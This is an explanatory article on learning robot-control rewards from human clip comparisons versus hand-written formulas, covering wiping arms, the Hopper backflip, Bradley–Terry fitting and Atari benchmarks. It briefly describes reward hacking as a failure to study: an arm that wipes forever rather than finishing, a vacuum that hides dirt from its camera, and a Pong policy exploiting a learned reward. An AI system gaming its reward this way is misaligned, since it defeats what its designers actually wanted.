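# When to Learn a Control Reward from Human Comparisons Instead of Writing It by Hand

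## Written rewards and rewards learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well each moment went. A training algorithm then adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total reward. In control, the branch of engineering concerned with making physical systems move as intended, the machine may be a robot arm, a vehicle or a simulated body. Engineers usually write the reward as a formula over measurable quantities. They can also show people pairs of short recordings, ask which is better, and fit a model to the answers that supplies the reward.

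### A robot arm wiping a table

*Learning a High-quality Robotic Wiping Policy Using Systematic Reward Analysis* (Liu, Kang and Ha, 2025) describes a simulated seven-jointed arm trained to press on a tabletop and wipe through two marked points. The *state* is everything the physics simulator tracks, including the curve and friction of the table. The *policy*, the learned rule that chooses the arm's movements from what it senses, receives less information. Its input is 46 numbers covering the joints, the tool's position and orientation, the next point to reach and the force sensor's readings. Twenty times a second, the policy outputs an *action*, which here is six numbers that move and turn the tool. The *reward function* then assigns a number to that moment.

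The sum of these numbers over a run is the *return*, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the largest expected return. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward *t* steps from now is multiplied by 0.99 to the power *t*.

A written reward is typically a weighted sum of measured terms. Liu and colleagues began with this one:

$$r = w_{\text{con}} I_{\text{con}} + w_{\text{force}}\, e^{-(f-60)^2/2\sigma^2} I_{\text{align}} + w_{\text{way}} I_{\text{way}} - w_{\text{ac}}\,(|a_x|+|a_y|+|a_z|)$$

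Each *I* is a switch that is either 0 or 1. The arm earns reward for touching the table and for reaching a marked point. The force term applies only while the arm moves towards the next point, and it is highest when the arm presses with 60 newtons. Jerky motion reduces the reward. A collision replaces the whole sum with a penalty and ends the run.

Every term in such a formula needs a quantity that a sensor or simulator can supply. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) lists the default weights for Wipe, a standard simulated task in which a robot arm wipes dirt off a table with a sponge.

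| Term | What someone must measure | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt wiped off | which pieces of dirt remain | 50 |
| Closeness to the dirt | distance from sponge to dirt | 5 |
| Contact | whether the sponge touches the table | 0.01 |
| Excessive force | force on the table | 0.05, subtracted |
| Abrupt motion | acceleration of the arm | 0 |
| Collision at the arm's limits | joint positions and collisions | −10 |

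In a simulator these measurements need no sensors, because the program already stores the position of every piece of dirt. In a kitchen, a camera and software would have to find the crumbs. But the measurements are needed only where training takes place. For its wiping task, *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (2019) penalised forces above 40 newtons, the payload of the real robot, yet the robot used no direct force sensing in the experiments.

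A written reward also needs a weight for every term, and Dierkes and colleagues suspect that practitioners have a rough idea of what matters but struggle to find the exact ratios. Units make the ratios harder to judge, because nobody can compare a weight on newtons with a weight on metres by eye. *CHEQ-ing the Box* (2025) puts all the terms of its polishing robot's reward on a common scale and uses weights that sum to one, which at least makes the proportions easy to see. Weighted sums are still common. In *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026), a robot-manipulation policy trains on one that puts a weight of 0.8 on moving the object towards its goal and 1.0 on the penalty for unwanted collisions.

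If the reward for each step is too large relative to the reward for finishing, an arm can earn more by never finishing the task. Liu and colleagues started with up to 29 points per step for good wiping and 1,000 points for finishing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value that fits their published bounds, an arm that wipes perfectly and finishes after 25 steps collects a return of about 1,450, while one that wipes perfectly for all 200 steps of a run without finishing collects about 2,500. Under this reward, the arm completed the task in only 58% of runs and often just kept wiping.

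Raising the bonus for finishing hardly helps. Finishing earns more reward than wiping forever only if the bonus exceeds about 99 times the per-step reward, and they estimate that a bonus of 99 to 101 times already makes it worthwhile to rush through with poor contact. They therefore changed the formula so that the arm earned its contact and force rewards only once for each ring of checkpoints around the next point, and lingering earned nothing. Completion rose to 92%, but the accumulated force error also rose, from 267 to 333 on their measure. Using a language model to readjust the weights during training then reduced the error to 243 and raised completion to 98%.

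The perpetual wiper is a case of *reward hacking*, scoring highly on a reward without doing what its designer wanted. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a robot vacuum cleaner that covers up dirt to hide it from its own camera. The survey also gives other reasons why rewards are hard to write. A single reward must both define the goal and guide an untrained learner towards it, which is why the wiping formulas include a reward for mere contact. Some outcomes, such as the death of a patient, ought to count as infinitely bad, but the standard algorithms cannot handle infinite values. A designer may also be unable to state a trade-off before seeing the resulting behaviour.

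### Fitting a reward to people's choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, opened with nearly the same chore, a robot that cleans a table, as an example of a task for which it is not clear how to construct a reward from the robot's sensors. The simulated tasks escape the difficulty because a table in a simulator comes with a list of its dirt. The method of Christiano and colleagues replaces the formula with a neural network, and runs as a loop:

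1. The policy, at first no better than random, acts for a while and the system records what happens.
2. The system picks two clips from the recordings, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a rater. For the wiping arm, one clip might show the sponge sliding over a stain and the other the sponge hovering above it. The rater chooses the better clip, or calls them equal. If the rater cannot compare them, the system discards the pair.
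3. A training algorithm adjusts the network, which gives each moment a reward, so that the total over a clip predicts the choices collected so far.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the network's rewards, exactly as it would on a written reward. The changed policy produces new clips.

When a reward is learned from comparisons, nobody writes down terms or weights, but the reward still depends on sensors because the network computes it from the machine's observations and actions. If raters judge the wiping arm by the crumbs it leaves, and the arm's 46 numbers contain nothing about crumbs, the network can at best learn to reward whatever in those numbers correlates with a clean table.

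The step from totals to choices rests on the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 as a way to score items from paired comparisons. Write *R*(A) for the network's total reward over clip A. The model assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two totals. If the totals are equal, it predicts an even split. If they differ by 1, it predicts that raters will choose the clip with the higher total 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings is used to predict how often the stronger one wins.

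To fit the network, the algorithm minimises the cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(A,B)} \big( \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \big)$$

Here μ is 1 for the clip the rater chose and 0 for the other, or one half for each if they tie. If the network puts A ahead by 1, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. If the network puts A ahead by 2, those figures become 0.13 and 2.13, so a wrong prediction adds more to the loss when the network is more confident. Over many answers, the predicted rates come to match the observed ones. If 73 raters in 100 prefer A, the best difference is 1.

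Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula because people sometimes click the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Without the adjustment, the predicted chance of an error approaches zero as the difference in reward grows. They assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers a predicted 88% to 84% and caps every prediction at 95%.

People could also teach a reward through demonstrations or numerical scores. Demonstrations require someone who can perform the task well, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a machine trained on them struggles to outperform its teacher. Numerical scores carry more information per answer, but Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

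### What the choices determine

If the rater sees everything that matters and chooses at exactly the rates the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and comparisons are unlimited, then the choice probabilities determine the return of every possible run up to one added constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) derives this result, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states it in this form. A larger difference in return always means a higher probability of choosing the better run, so each probability corresponds to exactly one difference: 73% to a difference of 1, and 88% to a difference of 2. Together, these differences determine every return except for a common starting level. Adding the same amount to every return doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the choices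 determine which policy is best.

Comparisons do not always determine the reward at each moment. A reward function could give the arm 3 extra points as it approaches a stain and take them back as it leaves. These changes cancel out over a whole run, so comparing whole runs cannot reveal them. They are also harmless, because they leave the best policy unchanged. Comparisons of shorter clips determine the reward more precisely, because a clip that ends at the stain includes the 3 points but not their removal.

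Oddly, the result depends on the raters making mistakes. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free choices carry less information, because they reveal only the order of the runs, not the distances between them. Suppose a broken glass, a dirty table and a clean table are worth either 0, 5 and 6 or 0, 5 and 100. A rater who never errs makes the same choices in both cases. But a hasty wipe that is equally likely to clean the table or break the glass is worth 3 on average in the first case and 50 in the second, so it beats leaving the dirt alone, worth 5, only in the second. Choosing a policy under uncertainty therefore requires the distances between values, which can be inferred from how often the raters err. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to err at exactly the assumed rate, and that real data sets are finite and often small.

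A more practical difficulty arises when runs differ in length. Adding 1 to the reward of every step raises the totals of two 25-step clips by 25 each, so the predicted choice between them does not change. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that this constant matters in tasks whose episodes vary in length. For the wiping arm, an extra point per step adds 200 to a run that never finishes and only 25 to one that finishes promptly, so the reward again favors wiping forever. Subtracting a point per step instead makes it more attractive to end the run early by any means, including a collision. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot distinguish these rewards. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments, partly because an early ending would itself have given away information about the task. They penalized events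 such as a fall instead of ending the episode.

### Before 2017

Several groups had trained machines on human judgement earlier. TAMER, a system from 2009, learned from people's direct ratings of its behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two independent papers from 2011, one by Akrour and colleagues and one by Cheng and colleagues. Many early methods assumed a reward that was linear in hand-coded features, and *SP3O* (2026) lists other common restrictions, such as a finite set of states and actions or a known model of how the world responds. Wirth and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which a robot arm learned to hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running. It learned from preferences together with scores from 1 to 10, and its performance levelled off after about 80 policy updates. The scale increased in 2017, when Christiano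 and colleagues had raters compare short clips instead of whole runs. The raters gave about a hundred times as many comparisons as in Akrour's experiments for less than ten times the human effort, and a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) also credits Christiano and colleagues with the first use of a deep neural network as the learned reward.

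An engineer who replaces a written reward with a learned one no longer has to measure a quantity for every term or choose its weight. Instead, the engineer needs a rater to answer several hundred or several thousand comparisons, and the rater can judge only what the clips show. A person can see that a sponge has missed the stain but may not be able to see whether it pressed with 60 newtons or 90, which a cheap sensor could measure. Whether the replacement is worthwhile therefore depends on the task, the rater and the sensors.

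## The simulated backflip, a task easier to judge than to write down

### Nine hundred comparisons

The best-known argument for learning a reward from comparisons comes from a simulated backflip. The robot is Hopper, a one-legged figure that moves only in a vertical plane. The Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Hopper*, describes a torso, thigh, leg and foot joined by three hinges. The policy's input is 11 numbers: the torso's height and angle, the angles of the three hinges, the speeds at which all five are changing, and the torso's horizontal speed. Its output is three torques, one for each hinge. Hopper comes with a reward for moving forward and staying upright, and by default a run ends when the torso tilts too far, so training on that reward will not produce a backflip.

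Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper from comparisons of clips instead of the standard reward, with the same settings they had used for ordinary benchmark tasks. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour at roughly four seconds each, Hopper could flip backwards, land upright and do it again. Meanwhile, the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper. Each clip lasted about a second and a half, so the 900 pairs come to some 45 minutes of footage, and the rater saw about 1% of what the robot did.

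They taught two other new behaviours in the same way. Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In the Atari racing game Enduro, where players normally score by overtaking, a policy learned to keep level with other cars after about 1,300 comparisons. Raters were told to penalise overtaking and falling behind, and to accept an empty road. The policy kept almost exactly level for a substantial part of each run but made mistakes when the background changed. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) presents the method's real purpose as letting people set goals like these, which the environment does not already contain.

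These three demonstrations are weaker evidence than the benchmark results in the same paper. Contractors rated most of the benchmark tasks, but the authors gave all the feedback for the new behaviours themselves. They also published videos and judged the results by eye, because no reward existed to measure them. The paper reports no success rate and no outside evaluation.

Some support came later from people with no stake in the method. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked six novices to teach Hopper a backflip by comparing clips for 30 minutes each. Across all the tasks in that study, participants made about 260 comparisons in that time, far fewer than 900. The best of the resulting policies performed a backflip, although here too the researchers picked the best video and judged it themselves.

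### The reward OpenAI wrote by hand

Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to hand-engineer a reward for these behaviours. For the backflip, OpenAI's post shows that somebody could. A footnote contains a reward function that took two hours to write, in a few lines of code:

$$r = -\omega\,\big(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,P - 0.05\,v\big)$$

| Part of the formula | What it measures | Effect on the reward |
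|---|---|---|
| −ω | speed of the torso's rotation, with backwards as positive | turning backwards earns reward, turning forwards loses it |
| 0.3 *h* | height of the torso | turning high above the ground earns more |
| 0.1 *P* | torque times joint speed, added over the three hinges | turning while the joints push hard earns more |
| −0.05 *v* | forward speed | turning while travelling backwards earns slightly more |

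Suppose the torso turns backwards by 5 radians, a little under one full turn, each second at its starting height of 1.25 metres, while the joints do no work and the robot does not travel. The reward for that moment is 5 × 1.375, or about 6.9. If the torso were half a metre higher, the reward would be about 7.6. A robot that isn't turning gets no reward, however high it jumps, because the formula multiplies the other terms by the rotation. If OpenAI had added the terms instead, Hopper could have earned reward by hopping without turning.

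Rotation speed alone would have been a sensible reward. Added up over time, it gives the total angle turned, so each complete flip would earn the same amount at any speed, and rocking back and forth would earn nothing overall. But with the multiplier, rocking earns a positive total. Suppose *P* is 5 while the torso rocks back, because the joints are pushing, and −5 while it rocks forward, because they are braking. At the speed and height above, each moment of rocking back earns 9.4 and each moment of rocking forward loses only 4.4.

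The formula made Hopper flip, but OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from comparisons. OpenAI did not explain why in its post, but one possible reason is that none of the formula's terms concerns the landing, the posture in the air or the recovery between flips, and the power term favours vigorous movement of the joints. A rater who likes a clean landing can pick the clip that has one, without having thought beforehand that landings would matter.

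The comparison of two hours with one hour is informal. It sets one attempt at a formula against one learned reward, and the people who made both did the judging. It also leaves out the time needed to build the software for collecting comparisons and learning from them, though that software can be reused for other tasks. Perhaps another hour on the formula and a term for the landing would have closed the gap. The footnote does show that a reward for the backflip could be written by hand. The first formula that worked produced a flip that the people who wrote it did not much like, and they could see that more easily than they could say how to fix it.

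### Three ways to teach the same flip

Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, trained Hopper to backflip with three rewards. The first was a written reward taken from Christiano and colleagues, presumably the formula above. The second was learned from comparisons. For the third, their own method, a person watched a 0.3-second clip from a video of a backflip beside a clip of the learning robot, and rated how similar the two were from 1 to 5. A network learned to predict these ratings, and its predictions served as the reward.

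| Reward | Human input | Best score on the written reward | Flips in 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | the formula | 19,860 | 2 |
| Learned from comparisons | 350 comparisons | 2,064 | 1 |
| Learned from similarity ratings | one video and 350 ratings | 3,365 | 2 |

The policy trained on the written reward scored by far the highest on that reward, since it was the only one trained to maximise it. Yet two of the policies flipped twice, and one scored almost six times as much as the other. Gandhi and colleagues say the written reward rises with the number of flips, but most of that difference must come from something else, such as the force and height that the multiplier favours. Anyone who judged the learned rewards by this score would conclude that both had failed badly.

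Comparisons did worst on both measures, but they had little chance to do well because the rater gave 350 answers rather than 900, and 200 of those concerned the random movements of an untrained policy. A difference of one flip is also weak evidence for ranking the methods. The video showed a Hopper that had already learned to flip from the written reward, so in this test the rating method depended on the formula it was meant to replace. But Gandhi and colleagues repeated the exercise with a YouTube video of a person doing a backflip. After 365 ratings, Hopper learned a flip from that too, even though it has one leg and no arms. A rater can use a recording of the desired behaviour as a fixed standard, which a pair of clumsy clips does not provide.

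### What "hard to formalise" can mean

People call a task hard to formalise for at least three reasons, and learning from comparisons helps with some more than others.

Sometimes a reward is hard to write by hand because nobody can name its terms, or because no instrument measures them. The elegance of a flip is hard to write down for the first reason. Every joint angle and speed is available, but nobody knows which combination makes a flip look good. A network can search for that combination in Hopper's case because its inputs describe the whole pose of the body. In Enduro, the problem is missing measurements. A written reward for keeping level with the other cars would need their positions, but the game supplies only a picture, so a designer would first have to write software to find the cars. The reward network of Christiano and colleagues worked directly from the last four frames and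 learned from the comparisons to pick out what mattered, though its errors when the background changed suggest that it had not fully separated the cars from the scenery. Comparisons could help in both cases because the network's inputs contained the necessary information.

In other tasks, the engineer knows which terms belong in the reward but not how to weight them. It isn't clear from the backflip formula why height should have a weight of 0.3 and backward travel 0.05. Similarly, few people could say how much a household robot should be penalized for scuffing a wall or dropping a fork. Comparisons can settle such trade-offs, but the engineer may not need a neural network. Fitting three weights to people's choices takes fewer comparisons than fitting a whole reward function, and it produces a formula that people can read.

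The remaining possibility is that no reward function of the usual kind, a *Markov* reward, can express the task. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state), not on what happened earlier. Suppose a robot jumps twice and must do one backflip and one forward flip, in either order. The state records which jump the robot is on but not which flip it did before. Take forward flips as the baseline, worth 0, and let a backflip be worth *x* on the first jump and *y* on the second.

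| First jump | Second jump | Wanted? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| back | forward | yes | *x* |
| forward | back | yes | *y* |
| back | back | no | *x* + *y* |
| forward | forward | no | 0 |

Back-then-forward beats two backflips only if *x* is greater than *x* + *y*, so *y* must be negative. But forward-then-back beats two forward flips only if *y* is positive, so no values of *x* and *y* satisfy both conditions.

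*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that such tasks exist under three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of *trajectories*, the sequences of states and actions that a clip records. One of its examples has the same structure as the two jumps. Another is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the robot's position. Always going left and always going up are both acceptable, so a reward that makes both optimal must make left and up equally good in every square. Zigzagging between left and up is then optimal too, even though it violates the task.

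Raters supply a ranking of trajectories, so the theorem also applies to comparisons. In the two-jump task, suppose raters always prefer a mixed pair of flips to a matching pair, and see each of the four possible match-ups equally often. Setting *x* to 1 raises the predicted probability of the raters' choice in one match-up, which lowers that part of the loss from 0.69 to 0.31. It also reduces that probability by the same amount in another match-up, which raises that part of the loss from 0.69 to 1.31. Any other nonzero value of *x* or *y* also increases the total loss, so the best fit sets both to zero and predicts an even split every time. Even a million comparisons would not change this result, although the raters never disagree.

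The solution is to give the reward memory, so that it can depend on what happened earlier. If the state also records how the robot flipped on the first jump, a one-line formula can give 1 point when the second flip differs from the first. A more general version is a *reward machine*, which tracks the stage a task has reached and gives different rewards at different stages. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs a ranking of policies that reward machines can express but Markov rewards cannot. A learned reward can also have memory if it is a recurrent network, an option Christiano and colleagues mention. The need for memory is therefore no reason to prefer comparisons.

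For some goals even memory is not enough. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. The expected return from this mixture is the average of the returns from always playing each move, so always playing at least one of the three does as well as mixing them.

It is unclear how often real tasks run into these limits. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each setting of tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. At nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, but people do not choose tasks at random. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, but it works only in finite environments whose workings are fully known, which rules out most robots. A reward can clearly express the backflip,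 since both the formula and the network produced one. That reward was hard to write because nobody knew which terms to include or how to weight them, and comparisons can help with that.

### Whether comparing is easier than scoring

The backflip argument also assumes that comparing clips is easy. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them, especially on control tasks and the new behaviours, but they published no measurements of this. They did measure how well a network learns when a program supplies perfect answers. On control tasks, comparisons worked much better than exact reward totals, probably because the totals vary so widely in scale. On Atari games, where they reduced rewards to little more than a plus or minus sign, neither was consistently better. Because a program supplied the answers, these tests don't show whether people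 are better at comparing clips or scoring them.

How easy the clips were to judge also depended on their length. Raters shown a very short clip needed a while just to understand the situation, and single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result. The network learned more from each longer clip, but less per frame. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for the shortest length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to clip length.

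Direct measurements of people come from outside robotics. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each experiment, they randomly assigned 100 participants either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. To make the two methods comparable, they converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes.

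| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
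| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for them the error is the rate at which participants disagreed. Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in every task, by 2 to 29 percentage points. If people compared two items by scoring each and checking which score was higher, the error rates would have been about the same, so they evidently compare in some other way.

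The times favour comparisons less than they appear to, because participants who compared saw the items in pairs and so gave half as many answers. For ten photographs, five comparisons took 31 seconds (about 6 seconds each) and ten scores took 70 seconds (7 seconds each). For search results, each comparison took longer than each score, 10.5 seconds against 9.3.

Fewer mistakes per answer do not guarantee a better final estimate, because a score carries more information than a comparison. When Shah and colleagues combined five people's answers to estimate the actual quantities, comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and nearly the same error for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). Their mathematical analysis shows that the squared error of both methods shrinks in proportion to the number of answers, so collecting more answers does not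 change which method is better. That depends on the noise in each answer, and comparisons are better when their noise is low enough. A later re-analysis, *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), found the strongest evidence of a difference between direct comparisons and converted scores in the more subjective tasks, such as taglines. The elegance of a backflip is surely subjective too, so people's judgments of it may depend on whether they are asked for comparisons or scores.

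White and colleagues had 20 novices spend 30 minutes comparing robot clips and another 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad, in random order. The novices gave 14 ratings a minute, but made 8.7 comparisons a minute. On two simulated movement tasks, policies trained on ratings performed as well as or better than those trained on comparisons, and the researchers preferred the backflip learned from ratings. Participants found rating less demanding, although they liked the two methods equally. Comparisons were slowest on Half-Cheetah, where many pairs looked nearly identical.

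This conflicts with Shah and colleagues less than it first appears, because calling a clip good or bad is far easier than estimating a distance in miles and avoids most of the trouble people have with keeping a numerical scale steady. When one of the researchers rated Half-Cheetah clips using two to eight categories, three to seven worked better than two or eight. Coarse ratings don't teach the network which of two good clips is better. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings to find roughly the right behaviour, then refining it with comparisons.

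Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) make a stronger case for ratings in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. Their method takes one clip from each rating category, ranks the clips by predicted return, and adjusts the network until the ranking matches the categories. Across six simulated tasks, it matched or beat three methods that learn from comparisons, and reached significantly higher final returns in four. All the methods were allowed the same number of answers, although each comparison requires watching two clips. But a program generated all the ratings from the true reward, so the test excluded the inconsistency that led Christiano and colleagues to avoid scores.

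They also tested the method on eight people, who each used between 4 and 12 categories and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards. The method still learned faster than an earlier rating method, and the average workload was low, at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Nobody compared clips, so the study is not evidence that people teach better with ratings than with comparisons. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) also reports gains from treating a rating as both a category and a number, but these gains are over simpler ways of using ratings.

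Another approach still collects scores but uses only how they compare with one another. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) assumes that a person's standards drift over a session but stay fairly steady for short periods. It compares every pair of scores given close together, treats differences below 5% of the scale as no preference, and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the rest. Ten scores yield up to 45 comparisons without anyone having to watch a pair.

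The difficulty of a comparison also depends on the pair. At the start of training, Hopper only flails, so a rater has little basis for judging which of two clips looks more like a backflip. A 2019 post from Stanford AI Lab describes this problem with a robot arm. When neither clip resembles the goal, people struggle to answer consistently, and their answers can mislead the algorithm. The researchers added a third option, initially the person's own demonstration, so that at least one choice was reasonable. The user study in *CRED* (2026) tested three ways of choosing pairs for a robot's raters, and median scores on a standard workload questionnaire ranged from 1.83 to 2.67 depending on the method.

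An engineer can choose between comparisons and ratings for the task at hand without deciding which is better in general. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few answers of each kind on items whose true values are known, then choosing the method with the lower expected error. A backflip has no true value for elegance, but the engineer can do as Shah and colleagues did with the taglines and give several people the same clips, ask some to compare and others to rate, and count how often they disagree.

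## Simulated walking and Atari games, where a reward already exists

The learned backflip had no agreed reward to score it on, so its makers judged it by eye. Benchmark tasks such as simulated walking and Atari games already have a reward formula. An experimenter can hide the formula from the learning algorithm, train a policy on comparisons alone, and then score that policy with the formula. An engineer whose formula already works has little reason to do this in practice, but the test measures how much performance a policy loses, or in a few cases gains, when it is trained on comparisons instead of the formula.

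### Seven hundred comparisons in place of a formula

Christiano and colleagues ran the test on eight simulated robotics tasks. Hopper, the two-legged Walker, Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant had to move forwards, a jointed swimmer had to swim, an arm called Reacher had to hold its tip at a target, one cart had to balance a single pendulum, and another had to balance a double pendulum. For each task, raters made 700 comparisons. The researchers also trained policies on 350, 700 and 1,400 *synthetic* comparisons, in which a program looks up the hidden reward and always picks the clip with the higher total.

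With 700 comparisons, the policies nearly matched ones trained directly on the true reward in all eight tasks, though training was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, even though the synthetic answers were based only on that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better *shaped*, so it guided an untrained policy towards good behaviour in smaller steps. For example, Hopper has to crouch before it can hop, and a reward for forward movement gives no credit for the crouch. But clips that contain a crouch tend to earn more overall, so the network may learn to reward crouching too.

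The contractors received instructions on what counts as good movement. For Hopper, they were to compare first how far the robot's centre moved to the right and, if the clips were roughly tied, how high it was. For Reacher, they were to prefer a clip spent at a medium distance from the target to one spent partly near it and partly far away. These instructions nearly state the reward formula in words. The benchmark therefore shows that a few hundred comparisons can teach a network a known goal, which is a weaker result than showing that people can supply a goal nobody had stated. The goals were also simple. Every true reward was a polynomial of degree two or less in the robot's measurements, and Christiano and colleagues note that a simpler model than a neural network would have been enough for these tasks alone.

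The near-parity also rests on little data, because each task had only one run with human feedback, against five for every other condition. One author answered the questions for Reacher and Half-Cheetah because time was short, and Hopper's progress was irregular because one contractor did not follow the labelling schedule. The researchers had removed the standard penalties for large torques, which raters cannot see in a clip, so the result applies only to goals that are visible on screen.

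### Seven Atari games

Contractors made 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games. The researchers blacked out the score display so that a network could not get the reward from the screen. The games were harder than the robotics tasks, and the results were mixed.

| Game | Learned reward against training on the game's score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 synthetic comparisons match the score or come close |
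| Seaquest | synthetic comparisons eventually come near, but learning is slower |
| Qbert | the same with synthetic comparisons; with human ones, the policy never beats the first level |
| Space Invaders | synthetic comparisons never match the score, though the policy often passes the first level |
| Breakout | synthetic comparisons never match the score; the policy reaches 20 points, or 50 with enough comparisons |
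| Enduro | human comparisons beat the score; synthetic ones learn poorly |

On most games, human answers worked as well as the same number of synthetic answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic answers. At that rate, 5,500 human answers work about as well as 3,300 error-free synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues list three possible causes of the gap: contractors made mistakes, they judged the same run differently from one another, and they worked at an uneven pace, so many answers covered the same narrow stretch of play.

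Human comparisons worked better than the existing reward on Enduro and better than synthetic comparisons on Ant. In Enduro, a car that steers at random hardly ever earns the points for overtaking. Synthetic comparisons have the same problem, because two clips without overtaking both score zero and the program rates them equal. Human raters tended to pick the clip in which the car made any progress towards passing another, which gave the policy something to improve from the start. That policy outperformed one trained on the score with the same kind of algorithm, and did about as well as one trained on the score with DQN, a different algorithm. An engineer with a disappointing reward formula could therefore also try changing the algorithm.

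On Ant, the instructions told raters to put standing upright first. The written reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but it was cruder and helped less. The idea of prioritizing this came from the researchers who wrote the instructions, and a better-designed bonus might have worked as well. Improving the written reward in a similar way would be harder in Enduro, which doesn't provide the other cars' positions.

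In Qbert, by contrast, where a character changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them, human comparisons worked less well than comparisons made by a program. Christiano and colleagues think that short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge. The clips lasted 1.7 seconds, and raters were told to judge only what happened on screen, ignoring how the character had got into its situation. The program compared clips of the same length by adding up the points, and an agent trained on its answers eventually played almost as well as one trained on the score itself. The clips therefore contained enough information to learn from, and the human comparisons probably did worse because people had trouble judging them.

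### Asking during training and asking before it

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered, using synthetic comparisons throughout. The test most relevant to an engineer's choice concerned the timing of comparisons. The full method collects them *online*, using new clips as the policy improves. When all the comparisons were collected *offline*, at the start, performance was poor.

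In Pong, offline training sometimes produced a policy that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same sequence of shots in extremely long rallies. A reward network learns only about the behaviour in its clips, and a beginner at Pong misses most balls and seldom wins a point. Early clips presumably taught the network that missing is bad but little about winning. Once the policy could return every ball, it played in a way that none of the clips showed, and the learned reward did not rank an endless rally below a won point. With online comparisons, a person would soon have compared a rally with a winning shot, and a single answer would have begun to correct the reward.

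The full method deliberately gathered most of its comparisons after training began. On the robotics tasks, only a quarter came from the untrained policy. On Atari, 500 of the 5,500 did, and the network trained only on the most recent 3,000 so that new behaviour carried enough weight. The exact schedule seems to matter less. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried asking for comparisons at steady, falling and rising rates and found no large difference on most tasks.

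When Christiano and colleagues replaced clips with single frames, the network learned less from each comparison. People's difficulty in judging still pictures cannot explain this, because these comparisons were also synthetic.

### Reacher and Hopper from a fixed set of clips

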